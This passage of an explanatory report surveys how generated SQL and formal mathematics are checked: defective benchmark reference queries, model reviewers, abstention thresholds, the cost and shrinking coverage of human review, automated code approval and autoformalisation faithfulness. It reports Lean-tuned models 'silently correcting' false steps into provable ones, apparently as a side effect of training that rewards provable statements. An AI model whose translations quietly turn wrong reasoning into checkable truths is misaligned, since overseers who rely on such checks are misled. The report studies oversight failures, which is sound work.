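BIRD had two annotators for each question, but experts discussed only the cases where their results differed, so a mistake that both made could go unnoticed. Corrections can be wrong too. In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, 16.2% of the first corrections failed a second expert's check, and some questions needed four rounds.

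In these audits, an unclear question or a faulty hint also counts as an error, so the results do not show that experts get half of their SQL wrong. To correct the 498 BIRD questions completely, the researchers changed 132 reference queries (26.5%). When they left the questions and hints as written, they changed only 80 (16.1%).

Some errors also depend on a convention. Zhu and colleagues, for example, count a query as wrong if it returns one film when two tie for the most ratings. The annotators worked with dozens of unfamiliar subjects, from Formula 1 to blood tests. An analyst who has used one company's database for years would probably make fewer mistakes about what its columns mean.

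Liu, Qiao and colleagues separately estimated how many of *Spider*'s reference queries are defective. They had two SQL experts judge the reference queries for a sample of questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded subset of 508 *Spider* questions. Their estimate is 17.5%, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. One defective query was for a question about a student called Timmothy Ward. It searched for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and returned nothing, so a model that found his phone number would be marked wrong.

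In both test sets, roughly one reference query in six is wrong even on the narrower count. That is a serious problem for measuring systems that are right more than 90% of the time, because the reference queries contain more errors than the systems' own queries.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also judge whether a query matches the question without a reference query. *NL2SQL-BUGs* tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 this way, on a collection where about half the queries were wrong. The models' average accuracy was 75.16%.

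GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same accuracy, 76.81%, but made different mistakes. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries but also rejected 31.5% of the correct ones. Gemini caught 67% of the wrong queries and rejected 14% of the correct ones.

False alarms matter more when the system being checked is accurate. Suppose that system writes 1,000 queries and 30 are wrong. At GPT-4o's rates, the reviewer would flag about 26 of the wrong queries and 306 of the correct ones, so only about one flag in 13 would be right.

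The six reviewers also had trouble naming certain types of error. None recognised any of the wrong join types, and none identified more than 7% of the mistakes with `DISTINCT`. Annotators, trained models and model reviewers have all had trouble with `DISTINCT`, so using one to check another may not help much with those mistakes.

Reviewers that can query the database raise fewer false alarms, but may still miss most errors. Zhu and colleagues' o3-based auditor, similar to the one in the earlier audit, was right in 90.6% of the cases it flagged, but found only 24.5% of the errors that experts found. The earlier auditor had found 138 of Arcwise's 161 faulty examples (85.7%).

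Differences between the two sets of human findings probably explain much of this gap. Arcwise's experts may have caught mostly obvious errors, while those working with Zhu and colleagues used a checklist that covered ties, duplicates and missing values, and examined each question before reading the auditor's report. An automatic reviewer's measured catch rate therefore depends on how thoroughly people have searched for the same errors. When that rate is as low as 24.5%, a clean report from the auditor is weak evidence that a query is correct.

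There is less evidence on newer models. Thinking Machines reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 score in the mid-80s on the corrected BIRD questions, but these scores measure how well the models write SQL, not how well they review it. In the closest test of a recent model as a reviewer, Liu, Qiao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine answers that disagreed with *Spider*'s reference queries. For each one, it judged whether the fault lay with the answer, the question, the reference query or the test data.

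GPT-5.6 flagged the reference query as suspect for 73 of the 203 questions it examined. Experts judged 54.8% of those queries defective, compared with 20.0% in a sample of the other questions. If these rates hold for all 203 questions, the model found about 40 of 66 defective reference queries, or 61%. This is much better than o3's 24.5%, but GPT-5.6's task was easier in one respect, because it saw a competing query and a database on which the two queries gave different results. The experts had also seen examples of the defects that the model reported, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

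Experts agreed more often with GPT-5.6's more confident judgements. The model reviewed every case in two separate passes, and a third pass settled disagreements. When it flagged the reference query as defective in both passes and marked the case as borderline in neither, experts confirmed the defect for 91.2% of the questions. When the flag depended on the third pass, they confirmed it for only 10.0%. An organisation could act on the clear cases and have a person examine the others.

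*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that one of its model judges caught every faulty reference query the researchers had identified in BIRD's financial database. But seeing the rows a query returned led judges to apply requirements that were not in their instructions. The researchers fixed this by withholding the rows. Extra evidence can therefore make a model reviewer worse, as the lists of alternatives did for some of Virk and Liu's human readers.

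### When the reviewer also rewrites the query

Many text-to-SQL systems have a model correct its own query before anyone sees it. This can lower accuracy, because a model told to correct a query tends to change it even when nothing is wrong. When Hong and colleagues applied one such method to the output of OpenSearch-SQL, accuracy on BIRD fell from 71.38% to 61.28%.

They express the effect of a correction step as

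change in accuracy = (TP × FR − FP × CR) / A

TP is the number of wrong queries that the reviewer flags, and FR is the share of those that it repairs. FP is the number of correct queries that it flags, CR is the share of those that it breaks, and A is the total number of queries. Their published rates for 1,534 queries written by GPT-4o imply the following numbers:

| Method | Wrong queries repaired | Correct queries broken | Net gain |
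|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction by prompt | 162 | 126 | 36 |
| Hong and colleagues' trained detector, followed by repair | 278 | 119 | 159 |

GPT-4o got only 56% of these queries right at first, which left many errors to repair. If the trained detector's rates stayed the same on a system that was right 97% of the time, it would repair about 12 of every 1,000 queries and break about 135 that were correct.

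Gong and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model reflected on its own queries, it repaired 233 and broke 24 in DIN-SQL, the weakest of four systems. With a plain prompt, which was more accurate to begin with, it repaired 22 and broke 21. For an accurate system, it is safer to leave the query unchanged and show the user the warning, because the user can then dismiss a false alarm instead of having a correct query silently replaced.

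### Refusing to answer when confidence is low

A system can also reduce errors by abstaining, or refusing to answer when its confidence is below a set threshold. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing that threshold so that the expected rate of wrong answers stays below a limit, such as 10%.

In the version that Liu, Qiao and colleagues studied, the model writes 50 queries for each question, and the answer comes from the largest group of queries with matching results, as in ReViSQL. The confidence score is that group's share of the usable queries. If 40 of 50 usable queries agree, the score is 80%.

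Choosing the threshold requires a set of calibration questions for which someone has already marked the system's answers right or wrong. With n calibration questions and a limit of α, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

A refusal never counts as wrong. The added 1 is a safety margin for the next, unseen question. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the limit is 10%:

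| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 3 | 4% |
| 70% | 75 | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 92 | 17 | 18% |

Of these three, the method would choose 70%, because it lets the system answer the most questions while staying within the limit. The system would then refuse any new question for which fewer than 70% of its queries agreed.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses, so the error rate among the answers it gives can be higher. In the example, 9 of the 75 answers given were wrong, which is 12%. The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. A shop that calibrated on questions about orders could not rely on the threshold for questions about staff pay.

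The method's most important assumption is that the calibration answers were marked correctly. If they were marked by execution match with a faulty reference query, the guarantee limits disagreement with that query rather than wrong answers.

### What a 10% limit meant in practice

Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured this difference with four specialist models on the 508 Spider-Realistic questions. They calibrated the threshold on half of the questions, measured the risk on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. They marked the calibration answers in the usual way, by execution match on the benchmark's own database.

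They then judged the same system by two stricter standards. The first was the test suite for *Spider*, which requires a query to match the reference on dozens of databases instead of one. For the second, two SQL experts examined every distinct answer from two of the models in one run, without seeing the reference queries. The experts had to execute the queries as well as read them, and they agreed on whether an answer was wrong in 97.9% of cases.

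| Standard used to measure the risk | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Execution match on the original database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Execution match on the whole test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The method worked as intended by the standard used for calibration, with a risk just under 10%. When experts judged the answers, the risk was about twice the limit for XiYan-32B and 1.7 times the limit for Kwai-32B. The researchers used the test suite's result for questions the experts left undecided. Handling those questions differently changed the figures, but the risk based on expert judgement was always at least six percentage points higher than the risk measured on the original database.

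The stricter test matched the experts' verdicts slightly less often than the original database did (77% against 79% for XiYan-32B, and 74% against 80% for Kwai-32B). It both rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. Experts judged that only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong. They also judged that 17.7% of the answers it accepted from XiYan-32B and 15.1% of those from Kwai-32B were wrong.

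GPT-5.6's review suggests why the test suite rejected so many acceptable answers. The review covered answers from all four models that matched on the original database but failed on the suite. GPT-5.6 attributed 26% of these failures to semantic errors, 37% to unclear questions, 21% to faults in the reference query, and 16% to differences that appeared only on unrealistic data.

Wrong answers can pass the suite when the model's query and the reference query contain the same mistake. Suppose a benchmark used the shop's database, and its reference query for total sales was `SELECT SUM(price) FROM items`, which wrongly includes cancelled orders. A model's query with the same mistake would match it on every possible database. More test data or a proof of equivalence from a tool like VeriEQL would not reveal the mistake, because both only check whether the two queries agree.

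The stricter test was still useful for setting the threshold. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues used it both to group the queries and to mark the calibration answers, the risk that experts found fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points. Nearly all the answers kept the same SQL, and the improvement came from refusing more questions and different ones.

The expert figures come from one run of two models, both derived from the Qwen family, on a single benchmark, so the exact percentages probably won't hold elsewhere. The method will still depend on the calibration marks in other settings, because it cannot detect when a mark is wrong.

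### When a check adds independent information

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different errors. Suppose each check misses 20% of wrong queries. If their misses are independent, only 4% of wrong queries pass both checks, but if both miss the same queries, 20% pass.

Voting among a model's own queries removes random errors, but Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *NL2SQLBench*, warn that it may amplify biases that the samples share. If all 50 queries for total sales wrongly include cancelled orders, the confidence score is 100%, and the system gives the wrong total however high the threshold is.

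Review by the same model has a similar weakness, since models tend to favour their own output, and repeating the review does not solve this. GPT-5.6's two passes agreed on whether an answer contained a semantic error in 95.6% of cases. However, its final flags on whether a reference query was defective matched the experts' verdicts for only 63.7% of the questions it had examined. The two rates cover different judgements and are not directly comparable, but they show why a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence of accuracy.

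Facts from the database are more independent, because the model did not produce them. Software can find that no student is called "timmothy", for example, and can run the same kind of check on reference queries. Gong and colleagues combined such warning signs with a model's own review, and their detector's F1 score, which balances precision and catch rate, was 25.78% higher than that of the best method that used only the model's review. But database facts cannot show that sales exclude cancelled orders, so a checker needs a definition that the model did not write to catch errors of that kind.

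The same caution applies when researchers test the checks themselves. Liu, Qiao and colleagues compared confidence scores based on grouping queries by their results on either the original database or the test suite. They measured how often a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one. In all 16 comparisons, a score looked better when the data used to group the queries was also used to decide which answers were correct. Grouping on the test suite improved the result by 8.3 points for XiYan-32B and 9.2 for Kwai-32B when correctness was also judged on the suite. When experts judged correctness, the gains were 7.0 points for Kwai-32B and 1.5 for XiYan-32B, and the latter could be due to chance.

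An organisation can also underestimate risk by reviewing only the queries that its checker rejects. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues used GPT-5.6's review to stop counting rejected answers as errors if they were not actually wrong, the measured risk for Kwai-32B fell to 4.8%, well below the 10% limit. The experts, who also examined accepted answers, put the risk at 17.2%. Reviewing rejected queries can remove false alarms, but finding the wrong answers that the checker accepted requires examining a random sample of accepted queries too.

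## What human review costs at scale

Examining a sample of accepted queries takes people's time, and most of the queries they examine will be correct. Suppose a review takes t minutes, a share e of outputs is wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. On average they catch one error in every 1/(e × c) reviews, so each error caught costs

t / (e × c) minutes

If they review everything, a share e × (1 − c) of the outputs is still wrong afterwards. With five-minute reviews and a catch rate of one half, the results are:

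| Share of outputs wrong | Review time per error caught | Wrong outputs left after full review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 minutes | 5% |
| 1% | 1,000 minutes | 0.5% |

As a model improves, reviewers must check more outputs to find each error, and review matters less. If reviewers miss more than a tenth of errors, a system that is wrong 1% of the time leaves fewer errors without review than a system that is wrong 10% of the time leaves when every output is reviewed.

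Even at 97.36% accuracy, the organisation that Memon and colleagues imagined, with 10,000 questions a day, would get about 264 wrong answers daily. Spending five minutes on every query would take 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers. They would catch about 132 of the errors, which is more than six hours of review for each one caught. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, each catch costs about $380, so full review pays only if the average error does more damage than that. An error in the annual accounts might do that much damage, though a wrong discount for Ana probably wouldn't.

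Reviewers could also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve and mistakes become rarer. If they caught only a quarter of the errors in a system that was wrong 1% of the time, each error caught would take 2,000 minutes of review.

### How long it takes to check a query

Five minutes is a reasonable guess for a careful check. *TQTS-Bench* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for databases that store measurements over time, such as sensor readings. Two annotators checked each of its 6,125 questions by independently writing queries and comparing the results with the proposed answer, and an adjudicator settled disagreements. The work took more than 600 hours and 30,774 query executions, or about six minutes and five executions per question. The six minutes include everyone's time, so each annotator may have spent only about three. But they had a purpose-built tool for exploring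 the data, which most reviewers would lack.

Users of the text-to-SQL product that Ipeirotis and Zheng studied averaged about seven minutes per question, including the time to ask it and edit the SQL. They let the model find the relevant tables and spent their time checking whether the SQL matched what they meant.

More thorough checks take much longer. For the training data behind ReViSQL, Zhu and colleagues had SQL experts work through each question by hand in two to four rounds. Hu and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours per question to list the possible interpretations for *ARCS*. A reviewer who spends five minutes will probably catch less than these experts.

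Checking a query takes people the least time when a trusted query for the same question already exists. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) translated BIRD's SQL into the query language of MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of tables. An AI agent revised each initial translation until it returned the same result as the original SQL, so this step took people almost no time. People still spent an estimated 27 minutes per database designing and checking the new data layout. A company could use the same method to move its existing reports to a new database, but not for a question that nobody has answered before.

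All these figures come from benchmark builders and experiments. There seem to be no published measurements of how long company data teams spend reviewing generated SQL, or how much of it they review.

### What a random sample can show

An organisation that can't review everything can check a random sample. Suppose reviewers examine 300 outputs and find nothing wrong. If p is the share of all outputs in which they would detect an error, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of detectable errors is about 1%. (A quick approximation for a clean sample of n outputs is 3/n.)

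That bound assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half of the wrong outputs, the true error rate could be as high as 2%, and if they catch a quarter, it could be as high as 4%. If the system answers 10,000 questions a day, 200 to 400 of those answers could be wrong even if reviewers found no errors in a sample of 300. Reviewing that sample would take 25 hours, and the organisation would still need to estimate separately the share of errors its reviewers catch, for example by planting errors.

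Sampling is good at measuring common errors. If a model wrongly counts cancelled orders in 5% of its queries, a sample of 300 queries will contain about 15 such errors. Reviewers who catch half of them will see the pattern, and the organisation can fix the cause by writing down a definition or adding an automatic check. The cost per catch doesn't account for the many later errors that one discovery can prevent.

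A small sample is likely to miss rare errors, even when they cause most of the damage. Suppose one query in 100 contains a mistake that costs $50, and one in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs $1 million. The rare mistake costs an average of $100 per query, compared with 50 cents for the common one. A sample of 300 queries will contain about three of the common mistakes, but has only a 3% chance of containing the rare one. Reviewers who catch half the mistakes they see would need about 60,000 checks, or 5,000 hours, for a 95% chance of catching the rare one at least once.

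Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, face the same problem in a proposal for AI companies. They want independent auditors to question researchers about work done largely by AI, and to halt that work if nobody can explain it. They calculate how many randomly chosen audits it would take to find at least one failure:

| Share of audits that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
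|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

These numbers include only failures that auditors would recognise. If 5% of the work deserved to fail but auditors recognised only half of those cases, they would need about 91 audits instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that when failures are uncommon, auditors need signs of risk to decide where to look. The researchers would still select some audits at random, because the failure rate among suspicious cases does not show whether the work as a whole is getting better or worse.

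### Review coverage when output rises

The best evidence on what organisations do when AI multiplies their output concerns program code, not database queries. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached that goal after ten months. By then, total code changes were 3.1 times the level of early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5.

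| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes tripled while the share reviewed by a person fell, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers as a group did more work than before, leaving written comments on about two-thirds more changes, but individual reviewers seem to have reached a limit. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it isn't possible to tell from the records how many did.

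The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. These measures would be even less informative for queries, because a silent error stays in place until someone notices it.

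Open-source projects have even lower coverage. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these changes, 61.38% had no recorded review, and 58.77% of the rest had only AI reviewers. People therefore reviewed about 16% of the total.

Many projects review few changes of any kind, so AI authorship doesn't account for all of this. In projects that had changes from both agents and people, 28.92% of the agents' changes and 34.52% of the people's went unreviewed. The figures from Duma and colleagues imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the changes in each group. The groups differed more in the kind of comments people made. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed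 test, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's changes. A project that counts every human comment as a review would therefore overstate how much people evaluate changes.

Surveys suggest that many people don't read generated code closely even when they are responsible for it. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional developers, about what they do before running AI-generated code:

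| Usual practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Read every line thoroughly | 25.0% |
| Read it, but expect to miss subtle errors | 44.8% |
| Skim it or run it immediately | 30.2% |

About half of survey respondents with at least eight years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with around one in ten of those with less. People who read more carefully also reported accepting faulty code less often. These are self-reports from a small sample, and careful readers may differ in other ways, so the survey doesn't show how many errors careful reading prevents.

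*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One developer said that colleagues who submit code want it approved rather than reviewed.

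Most developers who used AI to review code thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. But Newman and colleagues found no link between using it and less difficulty keeping up with reviews. Developers who had used it reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because those with the heaviest workloads were the most likely to try it. Developers thought one of the most helpful measures was having code authors and their tools do more checking before a change reaches the reviewer. For queries, this could mean that the system attaches its definitions and a few example rows.

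These findings don't show exactly what would happen with queries, because a code change usually goes through review before it becomes part of a product, whereas a manager who asks a question expects an answer within seconds. Most text-to-SQL review will probably fall to the person who asked, who knows what they meant but may not be able to read SQL. If 2,000 employees each asked five questions a day and spent five minutes checking each answer, the total would still be 833 hours a day, but it would not appear in any budget as a cost of review.

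### Approving low-risk changes automatically

An organisation can decide which outputs need human review rather than letting coverage shrink unplanned. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without human review. At Meta, the number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, and the average change had about doubled in size.

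RADAR puts most AI-written changes through three checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person:

- Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting law.
- A trained model estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious failure, and the change must fall below a set risk level. The standard limit for AI-written changes admits the safest 20%, while sources with a good record can have a limit that admits the safest 50%.
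- A language model reads the code. It must classify every part as a safe type of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Approved changes from automated tools wait for a set period before they take effect, so a person can still reject them. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use.

Adams and colleagues give an example setting at which the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause serious failures. Suppose an organisation has an equally good model for queries. It has 10,000 queries, 100 of them wrong, and time to review 1,000 for five minutes each. Reviewers catch half of the wrong queries they see.

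| Queries reviewed | Wrong queries among them | Errors caught | Time per error caught | Wrong queries nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 5 | 1,000 minutes | 90 |
| The riskiest 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 167 minutes | 40 |

Reviewers catch six times as many errors with the same amount of work because 6% of the queries they review are wrong, instead of 1%. Even so, 70 of the 100 wrong queries would reach users, 40 of them unreviewed and 30 approved by a reviewer who missed the error.

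Meta's safety figures for RADAR are hard to interpret. Developers reversed the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused serious failures a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they seem safe, so they would probably have caused fewer failures whoever reviewed them. A fair test would randomly assign equally safe-looking changes to RADAR or to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

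It would also be harder to build a risk model for queries. Meta's model predicts which changes will cause serious failures in its products, and the company keeps records of such failures. A wrong sales total usually leaves no such record. An organisation would have to create examples by having people check a random sample of queries, or begin with simple rules, such as reviewing any query that uses an unfamiliar table. It should also consider how it will use the result, since a query for a tax return may deserve a check even if it is very likely to be correct.

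### What each way of choosing lets through

Organisations can also direct reviewers to the queries in which the system has least confidence, or have them approve a query once and then reuse it. Each method of saving reviewers' time lets different errors through:

| Method | What people review | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A few queries of every kind | Most individual errors |
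| Risk | Queries that resemble past failures or have serious consequences | New kinds of error, and errors in queries that look routine |
| Confidence | Queries on which the model's attempts disagree | Mistakes that all the attempts share |
| Approved queries | Each reusable query once | Faults missed at approval, and correct queries used for the wrong question |

Measuring confidence takes little extra work if the system already writes several queries for each question. A system that refuses to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold could pass those questions to a person instead. This uses reviewers' time well only when the model's attempts don't all make the same mistake.

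An AI reviewer's warnings can also be used to choose what experts review. Jin and colleagues propose that, when a benchmark is being built, an AI agent should examine each new reference query and experts should review only the queries it flags. About 83% of the agent's warnings about BIRD were correct, so people would waste little time on false ones. But a similar agent missed about three-quarters of the errors in BIRD's training data, and the proposed procedure would have let all of those through without expert review.

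Warnings from comparing results can waste more time. *AptMQL-Bench* reports a review of 100 answers from Claude Opus 4.5 that did not match the reference result, of which 37 were judged acceptable. Many of the 37 differed only in how they broke ties or laid out the rows. Reviewers given these 100 cases would have spent over a third of their effort on answers that needed no correction.

### Reusing approved queries

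One review can cover many answers if the reviewed query is reused. The shop could take the query for Ana's average order, replace her name with a placeholder, and have an expert approve the result. The model would then only have to choose the approved query and fill in a customer's name. If staff use the query 200 times in a year, an hour of review comes to 18 seconds per use. At that rate, the shop could reasonably have two experts check the query separately and test it on small example databases.

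Meta has a similar rule for code. When a tool makes a fully specified change, such as renaming a function everywhere, reviewers can approve the tool, and its changes then skip individual AI review. If a language model writes the changes, Meta checks each one, because the output can vary. Likewise, in SQL, filling in a name leaves the approved logic intact, but if the model also adds a condition or swaps a table, it creates a new query that nobody has approved.

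Any fault that the experts miss before giving approval will recur in all 200 answers. BIRD's annotation process still left about one in six reference queries wrong. A low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean that few errors remain, because reviewers may be missing them. Jin and colleagues note that Spider 2.0's creators corrected 45% of the examples in a first round of checks and only 5% in a second, yet the later audit still found problems in most of the examples it covered.

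The model can also choose the wrong approved query. If the manager asks what Ana usually pays for an item, the model might choose the query for her average order, which would correctly return 45 but wouldn't answer the question. A manager who doesn't program can catch this mistake more easily than a fault in SQL if the system shows the query's description next to the result, because they only have to compare "average order value" with the question.

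Approvals also become outdated. If the shop starts recording refunds as items with negative prices, the approved query will give different averages even though it is unchanged. The shop could rerun its saved examples whenever someone changes a table or view, but someone would have to add new examples that include refunds. Meta allows automatic approval of its coding agent's changes only if changes made under the same set of instructions caused no serious failures in the previous 60 days. For queries, a clean record is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody has checked. It would be better for the shop to give each approval an expiry date and have someone recheck the query against current data and definitions.

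## The same problem in formal mathematics and program specifications

A person still has to judge whether each of a shop's approved queries means what it should, however often the shop rechecks them. Mathematics and software verification have much stronger automatic checks than SQL, because software can confirm that a result holds in every possible case. But a proof covers only its formal statement, and someone still has to judge whether that statement is the right one.

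### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a popular one, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, and nobody has to read the proof to be confident of this.

The kernel receives only the formal text, just as a database engine receives only the query. As Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation*, Lean can certify the theorem a model wrote, but not that it is the theorem the user meant. This matters little when people have already agreed on the formal statement and the model only has to prove it, but much more in autoformalisation, where the model also translates the statement from ordinary language. The translation is faithful if it means the same as the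 original.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example based on the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set. Call the function f and the set K. In Lean, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

| Version | Conclusion in Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | At some point x, f is at least as high as at every point of K |
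| Altered | `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | For each point y, there is a point x where f is at least as high |

The altered version is trivial, because for each y, x can be y itself. It is true even where the theorem fails. For example, the function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, since there is always a larger number in that range, but it still satisfies the altered version. Lean will accept a proof of either version, so a successful proof does not show which one the model wrote.

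A third version leaves out the condition that K contains at least one point. This makes the statement false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The informal sentence also leaves out the condition, but mathematicians take it for granted, just as the shop's manager takes it for granted that cancelled orders aren't sales.

When a statement is false, attempts to prove it fail, which gives some warning. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes using AI agents to build a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck the statement when proofs keep failing. The altered extreme value theorem would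 give no such warning, much like a silent error in SQL.

### How often the meaning changes

Mohammad and Sheikh report that 19% of an AI system's formal statements in graduate-level analysis had drifted in meaning. The figure seems to come from a pilot study in which people labelled 400 randomly chosen outputs. The paper describes the pilot only briefly and identifies the system only as "state-of-the-art", so the figure is a rough estimate for one system. The rate was 19.4% in a separate set of 384 outputs that two experts labelled independently.

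Zhang and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, with access to search and Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% passed both AI judges, which checked whether they were faithful to the original statements. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that Lean accepted but at least one judge rejected. A majority confirmed 54 as real errors, so at least 23.8% of the agent's translations were valid Lean with the wrong meaning. Most of the agent's improvement in producing valid Lean came from the error messages, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that the judges rejected. As in text-to-SQL, error messages help a model fix the form of its output more than the meaning.

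The newest models do much better. When models had one attempt per statement, GPT-5.2 as a judge accepted 83% of translations by both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. An AI review of the 54 rejected translations from the two newer models found only four real errors. Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly judging its own work, and the review did not cover translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Still, the best models now seem to make few outright mistranslations of textbook statements.

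People make these mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. These rates are similar to or higher than the share of wrong reference queries in BIRD.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in ProofNet. A theorem in a linear algebra textbook applies to vector spaces over the real and the complex numbers, but its formal version covered only the complex case. A reviewer comparing the two statements could easily miss this, because the book explains earlier which numbers it means. Experts can also disagree about what counts as faithful. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One dispute was about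 whether a formal statement had to spell out a property that Lean supplies automatically.

### When a translation corrects the mistake it should expose

An overseer might use Lean to check a model's reasoning by translating each step into a formal statement and trying to prove it. This works only if false steps are still false after translation. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) use "silent correction" for cases where a false informal claim becomes a true formal one.

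In one of their examples, a correct step started from the assumption that 3ˣ = 5 and arrived at 45. (This would be right for 3ˣ⁺², which is 9 × 5.) The researchers changed 45 to 51, which made the step false. Kimina, a model fine-tuned to write Lean, kept the 51 but declared x to be a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows logically from an impossible assumption. The formal statement was therefore true, and a proof of it would make the wrong step look correct.

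To measure how often this happens, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had found free of errors, then used a language model to alter each step to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. A proof of an altered step is strong evidence that the system silently corrected it, since AI judges found that 97.8% of the alterations had made the step false.

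All four systems fine-tuned for Lean often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, made these silent corrections most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them much less often. Cornish and colleagues think the cause is probably training that favours provable statements. Rewarding text-to-SQL models for execution match creates a similar problem.

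The test gives only a lower bound on how many translations are unfaithful, because it detects a change of meaning only if the change makes a true claim false or a false claim true. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could pass the test by translating every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong step as 0 = 1, without preserving the meaning of any step.

### Translating back and testing equivalence

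One way to check a translation without a reference answer is to translate it back and then repeat the original translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates each rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

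With Claude Opus 4.6, 44.7% of the traffic rules passed at first and 85.3% passed after up to three rounds of repair. One of the researchers judged 25 formal rules without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, one was slightly wrong, compared with three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight failures were false alarms, in which the first translation was right but a later one was wrong. Passing is therefore some evidence that a translation is faithful, though the sample is tiny.

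The check cannot find a mistake that appears in both formal versions. For example, the shop's query for total sales, `SELECT SUM(price) FROM items`, is faulty, but a model would translate it into English as "the total price of all items" and then write the same query from that sentence.

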